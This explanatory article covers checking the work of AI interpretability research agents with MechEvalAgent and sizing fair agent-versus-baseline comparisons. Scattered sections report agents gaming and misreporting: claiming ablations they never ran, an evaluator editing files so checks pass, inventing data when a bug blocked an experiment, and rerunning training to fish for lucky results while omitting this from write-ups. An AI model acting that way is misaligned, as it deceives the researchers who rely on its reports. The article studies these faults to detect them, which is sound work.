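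Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, to support claims, for example that a model knew its code was concealing misbehaviour. Detecting a concept like concealment can be useful even if it doesn't help predict the effects of edits. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that these claims often imply a cause, and recommend treating tool-based evidence for causes as only suggestive. They add that most of these case studies do not compare the tool with someone who reads only the transcript, so it is usually unclear how much the tool contributed.

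## Checking an agent's research record and sizing a fair comparison

An interpretability agent can reach a correct description through faulty experiments or write a convincing report about experiments it never ran. Scoring the description reveals neither problem. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, therefore built MechEvalAgent, which checks interpretability research against its code, data and logs. It found faults in most of the 30 projects they gave it, though many of the faults were minor.

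Even if an agent's research record is faultless, showing that agents beat one-shot methods also requires giving both the same budget and testing enough units to tell a real lead from chance. Detecting a two-point lead could easily take 200 units, and several of the published comparisons used 100 or fewer.

### What MechEvalAgent checks

MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code and gives each project a pass or a fail on every item of a fixed checklist. The items cover three things:

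- **Coherence.** The code should follow the plan, the conclusions should match the recorded results, and the main results should come with error bars or a significance test. If an agent did the research, MechEvalAgent also compares the work with the agent's instructions.
- **Reproducibility.** The code should run and compute what the researchers describe. The same model then repeats the work in a fresh session, and its numbers should fall within 5% of the originals.
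- **Generalisability.** The finding should hold for at least one example on a new model and one on new data. Any new method should also work on a similar task.

The fresh session gets the plan and the code but not the report, so it can't copy the conclusions or work backwards from the numbers. A separate agent then compares the two sets of results.

The generalisability check is the weakest because it requires only one successful example, and the evaluator has up to three tries to find a suitable model or dataset. If a false finding had a 30% chance of seeming to hold on each try, it would pass with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. None of the agent-written projects failed this check.

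### Thirty projects

In ten of the projects, an agent tried to replicate known results, such as the IOI circuit. In another ten, an agent worked on open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The last ten were published projects by human researchers. MechEvalAgent evaluated every project three times, and an item counted as failed if it failed in any run.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. The second figure comes almost entirely from missing statistics:

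| Coherence item | Projects that failed, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Conclusions match the recorded results | 1 |
| Code follows the plan | 7 |
| Effects are large enough to matter | 2 |
| Choices and conclusions have a justification | 7 |
| Main results have error bars or a test | 24 |

The first row follows from the paper's average failure rate of 27.3% for these five items. All 20 agent-written projects failed the last item, compared with four of the ten human ones. Omitting error bars is a serious flaw in any comparison of average scores, because without them readers can't tell a small lead from noise.

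Items about code quality failed 60% of the time, but these failures include errors an agent fixed in its next block of code and blocks it copied instead of writing a reusable function. Overall pass rates were similar for replications (75.0%), open questions (75.7%) and human projects (78.9%).

The three-run rule also raises the failure rates. If each run had a 10% chance of wrongly failing an item, at least one of three independent runs would do so 27% of the time, but a majority would only about 3% of the time. Even by majority vote, 80% of projects still failed the item for missing statistics, so that finding is not an artefact of the rule.

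Two of the replications had more serious faults. In the IOI project, the agent concluded that its results strongly supported the expected circuit. But in its own log, the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, which means the circuit alone slightly favored the wrong one. The published circuit keeps 87%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent relied on its memory of earlier work.

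In a project on acronyms, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's outputs and the full model's, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples and had not said so in its report. This unreported choice made the result look worse, but it could just as easily have inflated it.

### Agreement with human reviewers

Three of the researchers reviewed the projects with the same checklist, one reviewer per project. Their verdicts matched MechEvalAgent's on 86.4% of items for the replications and 80.5% for each of the other two groups. With majority votes, overall agreement was 89.4%.

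Agreement of 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because most items pass. MechEvalAgent passed about 76% of them, and the human reviewers recorded fewer failures than it did, so an evaluator that passed every item would probably have agreed with the humans more than 76% of the time. However, MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that the humans found, while an evaluator that passed every item would have found none.

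MechEvalAgent also reported 51 failures that the humans had missed, but this number is uncertain. MechEvalAgent and the humans agreed on whether code was redundant for only 30–40% of projects, mostly because MechEvalAgent flagged copied blocks and the humans did not. They disagreed on about 20 of the 30 projects, so copied code could account for a large part of the 51. The paper's appendix also gives an average of 4.57 extra issues per project, which would total 137 across the 30 projects.

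Some of the extra findings were important. The human reviewer of the acronyms project noticed nothing wrong. On another project, a reviewer criticised the agent for switching models without a reason, but the code switched only if the first model failed to load. Humans also caught errors that MechEvalAgent missed. In a study of multilingual instructions, the research agent credited a neuron with an effect of +0.13 across the whole task, although the figure came from a single translation task.

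Running the code matters a great deal, since agreement with humans fell to about 45% for evaluators that could read the report or the code but not run anything. These evaluators tended to mark items as failed too readily, so the low agreement doesn't mean they missed most errors.

Human reviewers took 2.2 hours per project on average. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour to review an agent's project and about an hour to review a human's.

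### Causal claims without causal tests

Agents sometimes report causal tests they haven't run. Tan's 2025 talk on an early version of MechEvalAgent, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes agents that claimed to have done ablation studies when their code contained none. In the HyVE study, Claude Code skipped causal tests on about half of the small circuits but did not falsely report running them.

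A subtler fault is validation code that doesn't test the claim it appears to test. Bai and colleagues found code that checked only whether an item was in a list, not whether it was valid for the task. In a circuit study, similar code might check only that head 9.9 is on the agent's own list of name movers, and so pass even if switching the head off had no effect.

To verify a causal claim, a reviewer has to find the line of code that changes an activation or a weight, then confirm that the reported number comes from the run with that change. If the outputs with and without the change are identical to the last decimal, the change probably never took effect.

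A causal test also needs a control. In a project on unanswerable questions, the agent ablated its circuit, but this had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random parts of the model. This result contradicts the claim that the circuit is especially important. The human reviewer had noted only that the justification was insufficient.

### Who evaluates the evaluator?

MechEvalAgent is itself a language model agent and has some of the same faults. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files so that an item would pass. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and added version control to detect changes. Even then, it sometimes altered code it should have copied exactly, and it used ambiguities in the checklist to avoid a failing mark. Because it checks replications by rerunning the same model, it may also repeat a misunderstanding and count the matching result as a success.

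Tan, a co-author of the paper, said that the team did not know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent. Using another agent to evaluate it would raise the same question about that agent. Comparison with human reviewers helps, but all three reviewers co-wrote the paper. No two of them reviewed the same project, so we don't know how often humans would agree with each other.

A better test would be to plant errors. Researchers could take sound projects, replace a real ablation with a list check in some of them, and count how many replacements the evaluator detects. They would also have to count false alarms on the unaltered projects, since an evaluator that fails every project would detect every planted error. If the evaluator detected 40 of 50 planted errors, its detection rate would be 80%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points.

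Some checks need little judgement. A script can rerun an experiment and compare two numbers, and its developers can test it like any other code. Having to check the checker matters most for questions such as whether a conclusion has enough support.

### Optimistic agents

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has used research agents in its daily work, and its *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) reports one clear success. The company gave its agent, Scribe, the genomics model Evo 2, an SAE and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked for interesting features. Scribe found a feature that is active on genes for ribosomal RNA. Human researchers had already described this feature in the Evo 2 paper.

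But the company found its agents biased towards optimism. When a bug blocked an experiment, an agent might invent data and plot the trend it expected. Agents called an F1 score of 0.5 a meaningful signal, and highlighted the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result. They also accepted 100% accuracy as a breakthrough when a mistake in the code had produced it.

Human review remains the bottleneck, and Goodfire recommends having a second agent criticise the work during or after the research. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code written by Claude Sonnet 4. Scribe also works in notebooks that keep code next to its output, and MechEvalAgent uses the same software to record its own checks.

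Goodfire expected many of these habits to fade as models improved, but they had not disappeared a year later. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that agents backtracked poorly from dead ends and drifted from their instructions, and that the same failures occurred with a second model. Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own tasks and found that none met the standard it expects of employees.

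In an earlier round of the same test, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could carry out. An interpretability agent with this weakness would gain little from being free to choose its own experiments.

Hong and colleagues also describe how GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key result about the models' abilities. An interpretability agent could likewise mistake an error in its setup for a finding if its code read activations at the wrong token and it concluded that a unit was inactive.

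### How many units?

Suppose an agent and a one-shot method each describe the same n units. For each unit, subtract the one-shot method's score from the agent's. The average of these paired differences is the agent's estimated lead, and its standard error is

standard error = s ÷ √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If s is 10 points and there are 27 units, the standard error is 10 ÷ √27, or 1.9 points, and the 95% interval is about ±4 points. Delphi's 2.2-point lead over an agent on 27 features would be well within that range. So would a lead of the same size for the agent.

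The number of units needed to detect a true difference δ is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s ÷ δ)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the power) of detecting the difference if it exists. For δ = 2 and s = 10, n is (2.8 × 5)², or 196. With 27 units, the chance of detecting a two-point difference would be about 18%.

| True difference | Units if s = 5 | Units if s = 10 | Units if s = 20 |
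|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 196 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 2 points | 49 | 196 | 784 |
| 5 points | 8 | 32 | 126 |

The 10-point spread is an assumption, and the 27-feature study did not publish the spread of its own data. A pilot on a few dozen units would give a rough estimate. The smallest number in the table is slightly too low because the formula treats s as known.

Using the same units for both methods saves a lot of work. If the two methods' scores have equal spreads and a correlation of ρ, then

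s² = 2 × σ² × (1 − ρ)

where σ is the standard deviation of each method's scores. With separate sets of units, the factor (1 − ρ) disappears. The correlation in the 27-feature study was 0.81, so pairing would cut the number of units per method to about a fifth.

### Runs, units and backbones

The differences vary for more than one reason. An agent may suit some units better than others, and it may also give a different answer when it investigates the same unit again. With n units and m runs on each,

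standard error² = (variance between units ÷ n) + (variance between runs ÷ (n × m))

Suppose the variance of 100 in the example consists of 64 between units and 36 between runs. With a budget for 270 investigations, researchers could run the agent ten times on each of 27 units, for a standard error of 1.6 points, or once on each of 270 units, for a standard error of 0.6 points. Spending the budget on new units therefore gives a more precise estimate of the average lead than spending it on repeat runs.

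Repeated runs are still necessary to judge how far to trust a single description. They matter more when one run covers many units, as with the groupings of circuit heads, whose quality varied widely from run to run. An early mistake in such a run can affect every head, so 64 heads from one circuit provide much less evidence than 64 unrelated units.

Adding units does not reduce the variation between backbones. If the agent's lead varied across backbones with a standard deviation of five points, a study with four backbones would estimate the average lead for backbones in general with a standard error of at least 5 ÷ √4, or 2.5 points. A study with one backbone can't estimate this variation, so even a large one can show only that the agent wins with that backbone, not that agents win in general. Since few studies can test many backbones, it is most useful to report the lead for each one separately.

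### Several attempts at the same cost

An agent gets many chances to improve its answer, so a one-shot method that gets only one is a weak opponent. The number of attempts that cost as much as one agent run is

attempts = cost of one agent run ÷ (cost of one description + cost of scoring it)

If an agent run costs $1, generating a description costs one cent and scoring it costs four cents, the one-shot method gets 20 attempts for the same money. It can vary the exemplars or the prompt wording each time, then keep the description with the highest score.

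If the true quality of the candidates for a unit follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five points, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or about nine points. An agent that beat a single attempt by five points would lose to a baseline that picked the best of 20. The gain from picking the best would be smaller if the model kept making the same mistake.

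A noisy scorer also reduces the gain. If its errors have a standard deviation of five points too, the chosen description will score about 13 points above the average candidate but be only 6.6 points better. Researchers therefore need to choose a description on one set of examples and run the final comparison on another. This also applies to agents that score their drafts during an investigation.

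Goodfire suggests having several agents work on the same open question, because one of them may find something useful and agreement between them counts as replication. This is a sensible way to generate ideas, but in a comparison, an agent that runs five times and submits its best answer has five times the budget, so the one-shot method should get the same increase. Agreement between five copies of one model is also weaker evidence than five independent replications, since all five answers may come from the same paper in the training data.

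### Choosing units in advance

Researchers who pick units after seeing the results can give one method a lead without meaning to. They may drop features that seem uninterpretable, or units on which the agent crashed. Suppose the agent returns nothing for 20 of 100 units, and both methods average 50 points on the other 80. If the researchers leave out the 20, the methods tie. If they count a missing description as zero, the agent's average falls to 40. Either rule can be reasonable, depending on whether a user could rerun the agent, but the researchers should choose it before they know which method it favours.

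The safest procedure is to list all the units of interest, draw a random sample, and publish the sample before running either method. The sample should exclude units used to develop the agent's prompts. If some kinds of unit are rare, researchers can sample separately from each layer, or from frequent and rare features, and weight the results accordingly.

They should also set the sample size in advance. A team that tests for a significant difference after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as it finds one has about a 14% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%.

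Agents can exploit the same loophole. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a better way of training a model. When they made little progress, both repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. An interpretability agent that is allowed to rerun its own evaluation could do the same, so the final test should run once, on units and examples the agent has never seen.
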